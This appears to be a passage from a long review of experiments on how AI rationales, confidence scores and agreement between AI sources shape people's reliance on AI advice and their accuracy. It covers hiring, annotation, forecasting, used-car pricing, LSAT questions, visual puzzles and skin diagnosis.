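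Evidence on hiring has the same limit. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people given recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose equally across groups. The experiment compared having recommendations with having no AI, so it doesn't show whether adding reasons would have made people more or less likely to follow the biased recommendations.

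### When AI advice changes the answer key

If the people whose judgements serve as the answer key saw the AI's suggestions first, the AI has influenced the standard it is judged by.

Suppose people and an AI each label 100 comments as hostile or not hostile. Without advice, people call 30 hostile and the AI calls 50. Both call the same 20 hostile and the same 40 not hostile, so they disagree on the other 40. People then review the AI's labels and adopt them for 32 of those 40 comments, or 80%.

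| | AI | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 50 | 30 | 46 |
| Not hostile | 50 | 70 | 54 |
| Agreement with the AI | | 60 | 92 |

If the labels people give after seeing the AI's advice become the answer key, the AI's measured accuracy rises from 60% to 92%, even though its own labels haven't changed. Someone who always copied the AI would also score 92%, while someone who ignored it and kept to the original labels would score only 68%. A rationale that only persuaded people to follow the AI would therefore seem to make them more accurate.

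Schroeder and colleagues measured this inflation with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama, Meta's model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. A second model would be a poor substitute for independent people, because the two models agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unaided workers.

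The size of the problem varies. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly, though the work took about 50% longer. Two people are too few to settle much, and they already agreed with the model on 70% to 80% of labels, so its suggestions could change fewer of their answers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a rationale either.

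The most reliable answer key comes from people who never saw the AI's output, as in the tutoring experiment, where experts labelled the messages first. Asking the same people before and after advice is less reliable. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) cites research showing that non-professional moderators often change their minds about whether a post is toxic even without new information. A before-and-after comparison would attribute some of these changes to the AI. The paper assumes that a written policy determines the right answer for each post. This makes the criterion more objective, but someone still has to apply the policy to unclear cases.

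### When reviewers changed their minds for good reason

A change toward the AI's answer is not always contamination. Researchers who review a field decide from titles and abstracts which papers to read in full, and they can miss relevant ones. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) compared people's decisions with those of language models on more than 1,000 papers from six software engineering reviews, then examined 108 disagreements. The models gave a brief rationale with each decision to include or exclude a paper.

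They classed five of these as human errors, though one was doubtful. In one case, two people had rejected a paper on time pressure and improvisation in a software team, although their review was about time pressure. Both models had included the paper. The rationales pointed to information the reviewers had overlooked, and an abstract is short enough to reread.

Rationales could also expose a model's mistakes. One model often gave a correct rationale followed by the wrong decision, probably because it mishandled the word "not" in a rule for excluding papers. Another time, a model rejected a study at Volvo Trucks because it didn't count the company as part of the software industry, whereas the researcher counted any company that develops software. The rationale let the researcher see this difference in definition and disagree, which would not have been possible with only the decision "exclude".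 Rationales can therefore be useful on subjective criteria because they show which interpretation the AI applied.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of the rationales, because nobody saw the models' decisions without them. An "include" with no reason given might also have prompted the reviewers to reread the abstract. The reviewers were looking for the causes of disagreements, so they had more reason to read closely than someone with many applications to get through.

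Reviewers for AAAI-26, an AI conference, were more divided. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), they said AI-written reviews raised points people would have trouble catching but missed others that people would probably have caught. Most said the AI reviews hadn't changed their evaluation, though a minority said they had. People may not notice when something influences them, and the survey doesn't separate the effect of the AI's reasons from the effect of its verdicts.

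Even a justified correction can distort the measurement of the AI. For one of the six software engineering reviews, a single researcher screened 162 papers and checked the decisions that conflicted with the models' before settling the final list. Mäntylä and colleagues used that list to calculate how well the models agreed with human judgement. Someone who hadn't seen the models' decisions would have to screen the disputed papers again to find out which changes were corrections.

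## Forecasts and prices: persuasive text beside an AI prediction

Whether a student passed a course is a matter of record, so AI advice can't change the correct answer. But people who have to predict the result can't check it when they decide.

### Neutral, persuasive and propagandist rationales

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 people one of two tasks. Half predicted whether an American adult earned more than about $108,000 a year (the $50,000 threshold in a 1994 census dataset, adjusted for inflation). The other half predicted whether a secondary-school student had passed a course. Each person judged 20 cases using a table of facts, such as age, education and hours worked, and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The predictions were correct for roughly 72% to 76% of the incomes and 67% to 69% of the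 students. One group saw only the prediction, and three others also saw a rationale.

The researchers varied how persuasive the rationale was by changing only the last instruction to GPT-4o. They asked it to explain its prediction for the neutral version, to use "a persuasive style" for the mildly persuasive version, and to use "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" for the extreme version. They kept only cases where GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three instructions, so people read different arguments for the same answer.

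One case was a 28-year-old executive who worked 28 hours a week. GPT-4o predicted a high income, and her short hours are the obvious reason to doubt it. In the neutral rationale, bonuses and stock options made up for the short hours. In the mildly persuasive one, the hours could imply a high hourly wage. The extreme one described her hours as "a strategic choice" and her degree as "a sword of triumph". Even the rationale with a neutral tone was one-sided, because it explained away the main fact against the prediction.

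The type of rationale had no significant effect on accuracy (F(3,312) = 0.91, p = 0.44), although Marusich and colleagues had expected people to get fewer answers right with more persuasive rationales. An F value compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, and chance alone gives a value near 1. The type of rationale did affect how often people followed the AI's prediction (F(3,312) = 3.15, p = 0.03), but the neutral version had the clearest effect, not the more persuasive ones as the researchers had expected. People followed the AI significantly more with a neutral rationale than with the prediction alone. The increase was only marginally significant for the mildly persuasive version and weaker still for the extreme version, perhaps because people found the extreme version unconvincing.

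Plain reasons therefore worked at least as well as rhetoric. I would not conclude that persuasive skill doesn't matter, because "propaganda and logical fallacies" is closer to a caricature of persuasion than a good example of it. People also learned the right answer after every case, so they could see how often the confident prose was wrong.

The remaining results come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not committed to in advance. People who saw the prediction alone followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With rationales, people followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase for wrong predictions was about as large as the increase for right ones, or larger. This suggests that people were worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw rationales, although Marusich and colleagues report no significance test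 for this.

People also took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive rationale. Ordinary reading time doesn't explain the delay, because the rationale appeared word by word and timing started only once it was complete. Of the people who saw the prediction alone, 30% scored higher than the AI, compared with 31% of those who also saw the neutral rationale, 23% with the mildly persuasive one and 24% with the extremely persuasive one. That difference was not significant, and over 20 cases some people will beat the AI by luck.

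The null result for accuracy also doesn't rule out a small effect. With 80 people per type of rationale and 20 cases each, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for the difference between two groups. Suppose a rationale made people 5 percentage points more likely to follow the AI's prediction, whether it was right or wrong. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, accuracy would rise by only 2 points, which this experiment would probably miss.

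The rationales probably didn't help people catch errors because GPT-4o had little information beyond the facts in the table, which people could already see. A student with no failed classes, few absences and plans for university can still fail the course. A rationale listing those facts would be accurate but support the wrong answer, so a careful reader would find nothing in it to object to.

### Judging the price of a used car

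Mishra and colleagues did detect a gain in accuracy. They recruited 240 non-professionals in Germany and Austria with experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each person looked at 16 online listings, with photographs and specifications, and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts who had not seen the AI's advice supplied the right answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the advice, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right on 12 of the 16. Half the participants also saw a rationale of one or two sentences.

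| | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The rise in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.007), while the fall in the second was not (p = 0.515). Putting both changes into the accuracy formula gives

change in accuracy = 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 3 points

The gain is plausible but uncertain. It was significant in the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025), but a two-sided test would have put it right at the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers calculated that the experiment could reliably detect only gains of 3.7 points or more.

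The rationales did not clearly help people tell right advice from wrong. The gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice rose from 9.9 to 12.3 points, but the rationale's effect on following the AI did not differ significantly between the two. These figures include people who also saw some extra information about how the AI had assessed the car. Among those who saw only the overall advice, a rationale made people follow about 4 points more of both the right and the wrong advice. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 63.9%, and nearly all of that gain came from following the AI more often.

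Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculate the range of accuracy possible for a given AI and a given rate of following it. Across all groups, the car buyers followed the AI on 69.5% of listings. At that rate, they would have scored about 60% if they had chosen at random which recommendations to follow, and about 95% if they had chosen the best ones to override. They averaged 64%, and would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation.

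Mishra and colleagues suggest that the rationales did not improve discrimination because they described the AI's assessment without adding evidence about the car. This explanation also fits the income and student forecasts.

### Agreement as a persuasive cue

The extra information came from two more assessments by GPT-5.1, one based on the asking price and the photographs, the other on the price and the specifications. Half the participants saw these beside the overall advice. The assessments agreed on half the listings. By design, the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement gave people no reason to trust the advice more.

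| | Overall advice only | Separate assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessments agreed** | | |
| Right advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Assessments disagreed** | | |
| Right advice followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the AI much more often and overrode a third fewer of its errors. Their accuracy still rose by about 4 points (0.75 × 9.2 − 0.25 × 12.5), because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If it had been right only half the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by almost 2 points.

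Visible disagreement between the sources made no difference, although one might expect it to warn people. Mishra and colleagues note that the display didn't explain what a conflict meant. The rationales didn't help either, since each covered only its own source and none explained why the photographs and the specifications led to different answers.

Treating agreement as evidence is usually sensible. In six experiments with 1,197 people in the UK, *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) found that people judge informants who agree to be more accurate and more competent, but less so when the informants share a bias. People often fail to notice, however, that sources aren't independent. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) found that participants were as confident in a conclusion that several sources had taken from one original as in one supported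 by independent sources. The car buyers were in a similar position because the same model produced both assessments, so a single error about a car's value could have affected both.

This weakness extends to factual questions. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), 78 American adults evaluated 60 claims after reading social media posts about them. Almost all moved toward the consensus, and for most it made no difference whether the posts relied on the same sources. The consensus was more persuasive for claims that were more likely to have a true answer. If rationales worked the same way, they would be more persuasive on factual criteria than on subjective ones, which is the opposite of how the MIT Solve results are usually read.

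A dissenting voice can weaken the effect. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people in an online experiment in Japan predict incomes, reoffending or the outcome of speed dates. People answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, each with written reasons, and then answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time. The table shows what people with three advisers did when their first answer differed from the majority's:

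| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kept a right answer against a wrong majority** | | | |
| All three AIs agreed | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| One AI dissented | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| **Switched to the answer of a right majority** | | | |
| All three AIs agreed | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| One AI dissented | 46% | 31% | 37% |

When some of the AIs dissented, people followed the majority less often, whether it was right or wrong. Rationales have the opposite effect, raising adherence to both right and wrong advice. Tsuchiya and Baba didn't assign dissent at random, so the cases that divided the AIs may have differed in other ways. Every participant saw written reasons, so the experiment can't isolate their effect.

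### Trust, responsibility and the limits of mediation

Another experiment with car prices used a much less accurate AI. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. People gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The original model was right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered some of its input data until it was right only half the time. About half of the participants also saw an explanation. It displayed how much features of the car had contributed to the AI's answer, as calculated with SHAP, and included no written rationale.

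The researchers counted harmful switches, where a participant gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and helpful switches, where a participant gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one. After the last car, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which divides the association between two variables into a direct part and parts that run through other variables.

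Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Perceived transparency was in turn associated with harmful switches in opposing ways:

| Path from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through assigning more responsibility to the AI | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

The direct path means that people who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches than others who trusted it equally and held it equally responsible. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switches. None of the separate paths to helpful switches was significant.

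Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, so their experiment can show that explanations made the AI seem more transparent. It can't show that this led people to trust the AI, stop feeling responsible and then accept its errors, because trust and responsibility were not randomly assigned. Someone who generally likes computers may find the AI transparent, trust it and follow it, without any of these causing the others. The questionnaire also came last, so people who had often switched to the AI's answer may have justified this to themselves by rating the AI as competent.

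The researchers tested other models, in which trust and responsibility influenced each other or combined their effects, and these fitted the data less well. But that doesn't rule out a common cause or show that trust came before the switching. An experiment could test the role of responsibility properly by telling a random half of the participants that they will have to justify their answers.

The simplest and most reliable comparison is between people who saw explanations and people who didn't. The published correlations imply that, over the 12 cars, those who saw explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches per person and about 0.1 more helpful ones. Neither difference was large enough to distinguish from chance. The mediation analysis therefore offers a reasonable hypothesis about how an explanation could both help and hurt, but the experiment doesn't show that explanations made people's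 decisions worse.

### When following the AI more often helps

Only one of the two experiments with written rationales detected better decisions, but their results are compatible because the 3-point gain on used cars is about the size of the margin of error in the income and student forecasts. Rationales may have had the same small benefit in both experiments, or a smaller one in the forecasts. GPT-4o was right somewhat less often in the forecasts, and the rationales there seem to have increased how often people followed its wrong predictions at least as much as its right ones.

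The two car experiments differ more fundamentally. Mishra and colleagues argue that following the AI's advice more often helps when the AI is more reliable than the person. That is a good rule of thumb, but, as at MIT Solve, the benefit depends on how accurate the AI is in the cases where people would otherwise have rejected its answer.

When people saw only the overall advice about used cars, they overrode it on 35% of listings, and the AI had been right on 69% of those. Persuading them not to override it was therefore more likely to prevent a mistake than to cause one. In the experiment by Matschak and colleagues, when people switched from their own answer to the AI's, their own had been right 62% of the time, so a more persuasive explanation from that AI would probably have done harm.

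A persuasive rationale can make decisions worse even when the AI is very accurate, if the person is good at spotting its errors. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases, and an expert overrides it on 10, correctly on 7 and wrongly on 3. The expert gets 94 right. If persuasive rationales lead the expert to drop half of the correct overrides and half of the wrong ones, the score falls to 92. A novice who overrides the same AI on 10 cases, correctly on 3 and wrongly on 7, gets 86 right. The same effect would raise the novice's score to 88.

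## Logic questions and visual puzzles: the same kind of rationale, opposite results

Unlike a forecast, a logic question comes with everything a person needs to check the answer, so a rationale is more likely to help people catch an AI's errors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, found a large benefit from rationales on questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) but none on visual puzzles. Other experiments with LSAT questions suggest that the LSAT result is less general than it seems.

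### An AI no more accurate than the people it advised

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a weakness in earlier experiments used as evidence that explanations improve decisions. In almost all of them, the AI was so much more accurate than people that it would have done better alone, which left people little room to improve on it. In the food experiments, for example, people scored slightly below the AI even with explanations.

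Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Some participants classified 50 beer or book reviews as positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of these, and unaided people had scored 85% to 87% in pilot tests. Other participants answered 20 four-option LSAT questions. The AI scored 65% on these, and unaided people had scored 67%. Each condition had about 100 participants.

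The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, the AI's estimate of the chance that it was right. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentence that best supported the AI's answer. For LSAT questions, it was an argument of up to two sentences, condensed from a preparation book. The book had no arguments for wrong answers, so the researchers wrote those.

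People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were more accurate than either the AI alone or unaided people on all three tasks. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% without explanations and 88% with them. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others.

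Book reviews were a partial exception: when the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could already recognise the AI's mistakes on these reviews and learned to rely on it less. On the LSAT, only 2% of participants described using the arguments to check the AI's reasoning, perhaps because checking took too much effort.

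### Visual puzzles: more confidence, no more accuracy

Cohen and colleagues used Raven-style matrices, which are grids of shapes with one panel missing. The solver has to find the pattern and pick the missing panel from eight options.

In their first experiment, 27 people worked through up to 16 puzzles each. For every puzzle, they gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer, then saw an explanation and could change it again. In one block of puzzles, the explanation was a written rationale from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the other, it was a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the answer of DCNet, a neural network. The figures below combine the two:

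| | Before AI | After recommendation | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The recommendation raised accuracy by almost 13 points but did not make people more confident. The explanation increased their confidence, while accuracy fell by 1 point. Both increases were statistically significant, but the fall was not.

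This design compares the same people on the same puzzles before and after an explanation, so differences between people don't distort the result. But the explanation always came last, so people may have grown more confident partly because they had looked at the puzzle for longer. A third look without an explanation would have tested this. People had also committed to an answer twice before seeing the explanation, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

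In a second experiment, 100 people solved ten puzzles each, with 20 people in each of five conditions. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Unaided people scored 24.6%, and the four groups with AI support scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. The differences in accuracy among those four groups were not significant.

People who saw a written rationale followed 84.2% of right recommendations and recovered from 16.2% of wrong ones. Another group saw the probability that the AI assigned to each of the eight options. They followed 75.8% of right recommendations and recovered from 37.5% of wrong ones. The accuracy formula gives

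with rationales: 0.6 × 84.2 + 0.4 × 16.2 = 57.0%

with probabilities: 0.6 × 75.8 + 0.4 × 37.5 = 60.5%

People shown the probabilities recovered from errors more than twice as often as people shown rationales, but they also rejected more right answers, so total accuracy was similar. The differences among the AI-supported groups fell just short of statistical significance for recovering from errors (p = 0.055) and further short for following right answers (p = 0.210). With only 20 people per group, these results leave open whether rationales made people worse at recovering from errors.

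### Logic questions: more right answers and more corrections

In the third experiment, 80 people, again 20 per condition, answered ten LSAT questions each. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 provided the recommendations and was again right on six of the ten. One group saw only its recommendation. A second group also saw its written rationale, a third also saw an expert's explanation, and a fourth also saw ChatGPT-5's probabilities for the four options.

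| What people saw | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With AI rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The accuracy figures follow from the other two columns. For the AI rationale, 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5%. For the recommendation alone, 0.6 × 62.5 + 0.4 × 27.5 = 48.5%.

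People with rationales were significantly more accurate than each of the other groups, and more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time. They did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which would not happen if the rationales were purely persuasive. The rationales for tutoring and forecasts, in contrast, mostly made people follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

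Most of the 24-point gain still came from people following right recommendations more often (16 points, or 0.6 × 26.7). The other 8 points came from correcting more of the wrong ones (0.4 × 20). Even with rationales, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

Those proportions depend on an unusually high error rate. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) found that GPT-5 answered 98.8% of 1,037 LSAT questions correctly, and that turning off the reasoning it does before answering lowered accuracy by at most 8 points. A score of 60% therefore reflects the choice of questions rather than the model's normal performance.

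If the AI had been right 98.8% of the time and people had reacted to right and wrong recommendations as they did in the experiment, they would have scored about 89% with rationales and 62% with recommendations alone. Rationales would have helped even more than in the experiment, but almost entirely by stopping people from rejecting right answers. Accepting every recommendation would still have scored much higher than both groups.

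### Why a written argument might expose its own mistake

Consider an invented question:

Every tram that stops at the harbour also stops at the museum. Tram 6 stops at the museum. Which statement must be true?

A. Tram 6 stops at the harbour.

B. Tram 6 does not stop at the harbour.

C. A tram that does not stop at the museum does not stop at the harbour.

D. Every tram stops at the museum.

The right answer is C. Suppose an AI recommends A and gives this rationale: "Trams that stop at the museum also stop at the harbour. Tram 6 stops at the museum, so it must stop at the harbour."

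The mistake is in the first sentence, which reverses the rule. Under the rule, harbour trams stop at the museum, but other trams may stop there too. A reader can find the mistake by comparing two short sentences. Someone who saw only "A" would have to work out the answer from the beginning, and might reverse the rule in the same way.

Suppose the rationale for a visual puzzle reads, "The shapes turn clockwise across each row while the shading moves inward, so the missing panel is option 5." To check this, the reader has to find the shapes, picture them turning, follow the shading and compare the result with eight small drawings. That is much of the work of solving the puzzle. A reader who gives up partway may accept the answer.

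Cohen and colleagues proposed a similar explanation in the first version of their paper. They argued that people have to translate a written description of a visual puzzle into a mental picture, which takes up working memory. A logic question and its rationale are both already in words.

None of the three experiments tested this interpretation. Some visual errors are also easy to check. If a rationale mentions a triangle and the panel contains only circles, the reader can see the mistake. A fairer test would present the same logical problem once in words and once in pictures, with rationales that contain the same mistake.

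### Other differences between the two tasks

The number of options could explain part of the contrast. Someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer and guesses among the rest will be right one time in three on a logic question with four options, but only one time in seven on a puzzle with eight. Some people may have noticed that a visual rationale was wrong but still been unable to solve the puzzle.

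The rationales also differed. For the LSAT, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences about each of the four options, including how it related to the argument, and showed participants the unedited output. Even when the recommendation was wrong, the text could therefore contain a useful comment about the right option, which a rationale defending only one answer would not.

Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar with LSAT questions, showing people arguments for the AI's top two answers. This didn't improve accuracy significantly more than showing the confidence score. But people wrote those arguments to support each answer, including the wrong ones, while ChatGPT-5 could point out an option's weaknesses. The expert explanations in the 2026 experiment came from the same set, and they may have done less well than the AI's because the experts had deliberately argued for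 wrong answers.

Different models supplied the advice in the visual experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced both the recommendations and the rationales for the rationale group, while DCNet produced the recommendations for the heatmap and probability groups. People who saw recommendations alone got five from each model. The researchers also selected the puzzles separately for each condition. If DCNet made its errors on puzzles that people found easier, the probability group would have recovered from more errors even if the probabilities had no effect.

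The LSAT comparison avoids this problem because all the recommendations came from ChatGPT-5. It still relies on 20 people per group, and it assumes that the groups were equally able and their questions equally hard. No group worked without AI, so the study has no direct measure of how hard the questions were. People who saw the recommendation alone scored 48.5%, less than they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Some may have put in little effort, in which case the rationales may have helped partly because they were easier to read than the questions.

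The statistics also probably contain an error. Cohen and colleagues report the same test result, H(3) = 22.30, for the group differences in accuracy and in error recovery. H is larger when the groups differ more, and with four groups it must exceed about 7.8 to be statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published percentages, assuming ordinary chance variation between people, gives about 24 for accuracy and 6 for recovery. The reported value therefore probably belongs to accuracy, and the group differences in recovery may not be significant.

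The most important comparison here is between rationales and recommendations alone. People corrected 38 of 80 wrong recommendations with rationales and 22 of 80 without them. If all the decisions were independent, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 15 points either way. Rationales probably help people recover from errors, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The gain in overall accuracy is much more certain.

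The researchers became more cautious about the visual puzzles when they revised their paper. The first version, *The Persuasion Paradox*, concluded that rationales could increase confidence and reliance even when they didn't improve decisions or made them worse. It said that rationales "underperform" probabilities on visual puzzles. The revised version says that the differences on those puzzles were not significant, and it concludes that designers should match the kind of support to the task. That is closer to the results, but the two tasks also used different models and different kinds of rationale, so the results can't show which feature of a task matters.

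### Convincing arguments for wrong LSAT answers

The mistake in a written argument can also be hard to spot. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) gave 400 people two difficult LSAT questions each. They answered alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers had the model produce both right and wrong advice and showed each about half the time.

One question was about a supernova seen in 1987. According to current theory, it should have left a neutron star, but sensitive instruments had found none. People read an argument that the theory was therefore wrong, and had to choose the statement that most strengthened this argument. The right answer was that such instruments had detected neutron stars much farther away, which makes it less likely that they had missed this one.

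GPT-4o's wrong advice was to choose another statement, that this was the first supernova scientists had been able to observe in progress. According to the rationale, this gave scientists a chance to test their theories with "unprecedented accuracy", so the missing neutron star counted against the theory. But watching an explosion doesn't show that the instruments could detect what it left behind. The reader has to notice this gap, because the rationale sounds reasonable and, unlike the tram rationale, doesn't contradict anything in the question.

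The next table covers cases in which people's first answer differed from the advice. It shows how often they switched to the AI's answer on the LSAT questions:

| Advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and rationale | 66% | 56% |
| With a warning to verify the advice | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Rationale without a stated answer | 58% | 37% |

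With the ordinary rationale, people adopted more than half of the wrong answers they had initially disagreed with, and adopted right answers only 10 percentage points more often. No group saw the recommendation alone, so the experiment can't show whether the rationale caused this. It does show that people can read a rationale for a logic question, with the question in front of them, and still accept many wrong answers.

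The last row tests the effect of removing the AI's answer rather than its rationale. GPT-4o argued for an answer without naming it, so people had to work out which option it supported. They switched to wrong answers significantly less often than with ordinary advice. They also switched to right answers somewhat less often, though that difference could be due to chance, and they took longer to answer.

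The plain warning did best overall and was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of how often people adopted right answers to how often they adopted wrong ones. But no change significantly improved accuracy, and results from two LSAT questions may not apply to others. A warning may also lose its effect after people have seen it many times.

Across the four groups, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the AI's advice than after they had made the right choice.

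### Probabilities instead of reasons

An AI can also show people the probability that its answer is right. This is quicker to read than a rationale and contains no argument. If the probability is accurate, people can follow the AI when it is high and think for themselves when it is low.

Earlier evidence favoured this approach. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that confidence scores led people to trust an AI's predictions more when its confidence was high, but explanations did not. Bansal and colleagues gave their comparison group a confidence score partly because they expected it to be hard to beat.

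But a probability helps only if it is lower when the AI is wrong. In the 2026 experiments, DCNet often spread its probabilities for visual puzzles over several options, and they followed its accuracy fairly closely. ChatGPT-5 was asked to write its own probabilities for LSAT questions, and it often gave its chosen answer a very high one whether the answer was right or wrong. This may be why people shown probabilities scored 47.0% on the LSAT questions, about the same as people shown only the recommendation.

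Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested uncertainty scores alongside written answers. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the written answer. The other groups also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. Accuracy was 66% without scores and between 62% and 65% with them, and the differences were not significant.

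The scores still changed people's behavior. Scores for each word made people agree with the AI more often, while scores for each step led them to open fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because they felt they had already checked the answer. Information about uncertainty can therefore discourage people from checking the answer themselves, as a persuasive rationale can.

Confidence scores may also be least useful when people need them most, which is when they disagree with an AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an initial answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When the players and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to decide whom to believe worked little better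 than chance.

Explanations that cited specific clues from the question did seem to help. Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when they saw one. But the researchers didn't assign these explanations at random, so the AIs that cited clues may have been better at the game. Players were also drawn to superficial features such as quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an AI was right.

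Another option is to use the AI's probabilities to decide whether to involve a person. Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect on the visual puzzles of using the AI's answer whenever its top probability was more than 10 percentage points above the next, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%.

Under the rule, recovery from wrong recommendations would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%, while the share of right recommendations that became final answers would have risen from 75.8% to 95.0%. The researchers calculated this from 20 people's answers to ten puzzles and didn't test the rule on new participants. On the LSAT, ChatGPT-5 was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so such a rule would have given people few chances to correct its errors.

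## Medical diagnosis: the same explanation for doctors and for laypeople

Diagnosing a rash from a photograph is a visual problem, like a puzzle with a missing panel, but doctors can also check an AI's reasons against what they already know about rashes. In an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, written rationales made laypeople follow an AI's diagnoses more often, whether the diagnoses were right or wrong, while primary care doctors seemed to resist the AI's errors. The evidence for the effect on laypeople is fairly good, but the evidence that doctors resist errors is weak, and wrong advice did mislead doctors in other experiments.

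### Four ways to present a diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes two experiments. In the first, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Beforehand, they studied a standard checklist of warning signs, such as asymmetry, irregular borders and multiple colours. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on 10 of the 12, close to its usual accuracy.

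In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors also saw 12 photographs, but had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most photographs showed eczema, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin, and the rest showed one of 30 other conditions. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. A group of 320 medical students did the same task.

Each participant saw the AI's diagnoses in one of four forms:

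- the diagnosis with a confidence score
- the same, with a heatmap
- the same, with three similar photographs that had the same diagnosis
- the same, with a few bullet points by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images.

The researchers trained separate networks to make the diagnoses. They then gave GPT-4V each photograph with the network's diagnosis and told it to explain the reason, even when the diagnosis was wrong. The rationale therefore couldn't record how the network had reached its diagnosis. They also told GPT-4V to list only signs it was certain of, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may have made the text sound more confident.

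About half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The others saw the AI's diagnosis from the start.

### Laypeople gained by deferring

Laypeople who answered alone first were right 69.7% of the time, and 75.8% of the time once they had seen the AI's diagnosis. The table shows the change in percentage points:

| What laypeople saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
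|---|---|---|---|
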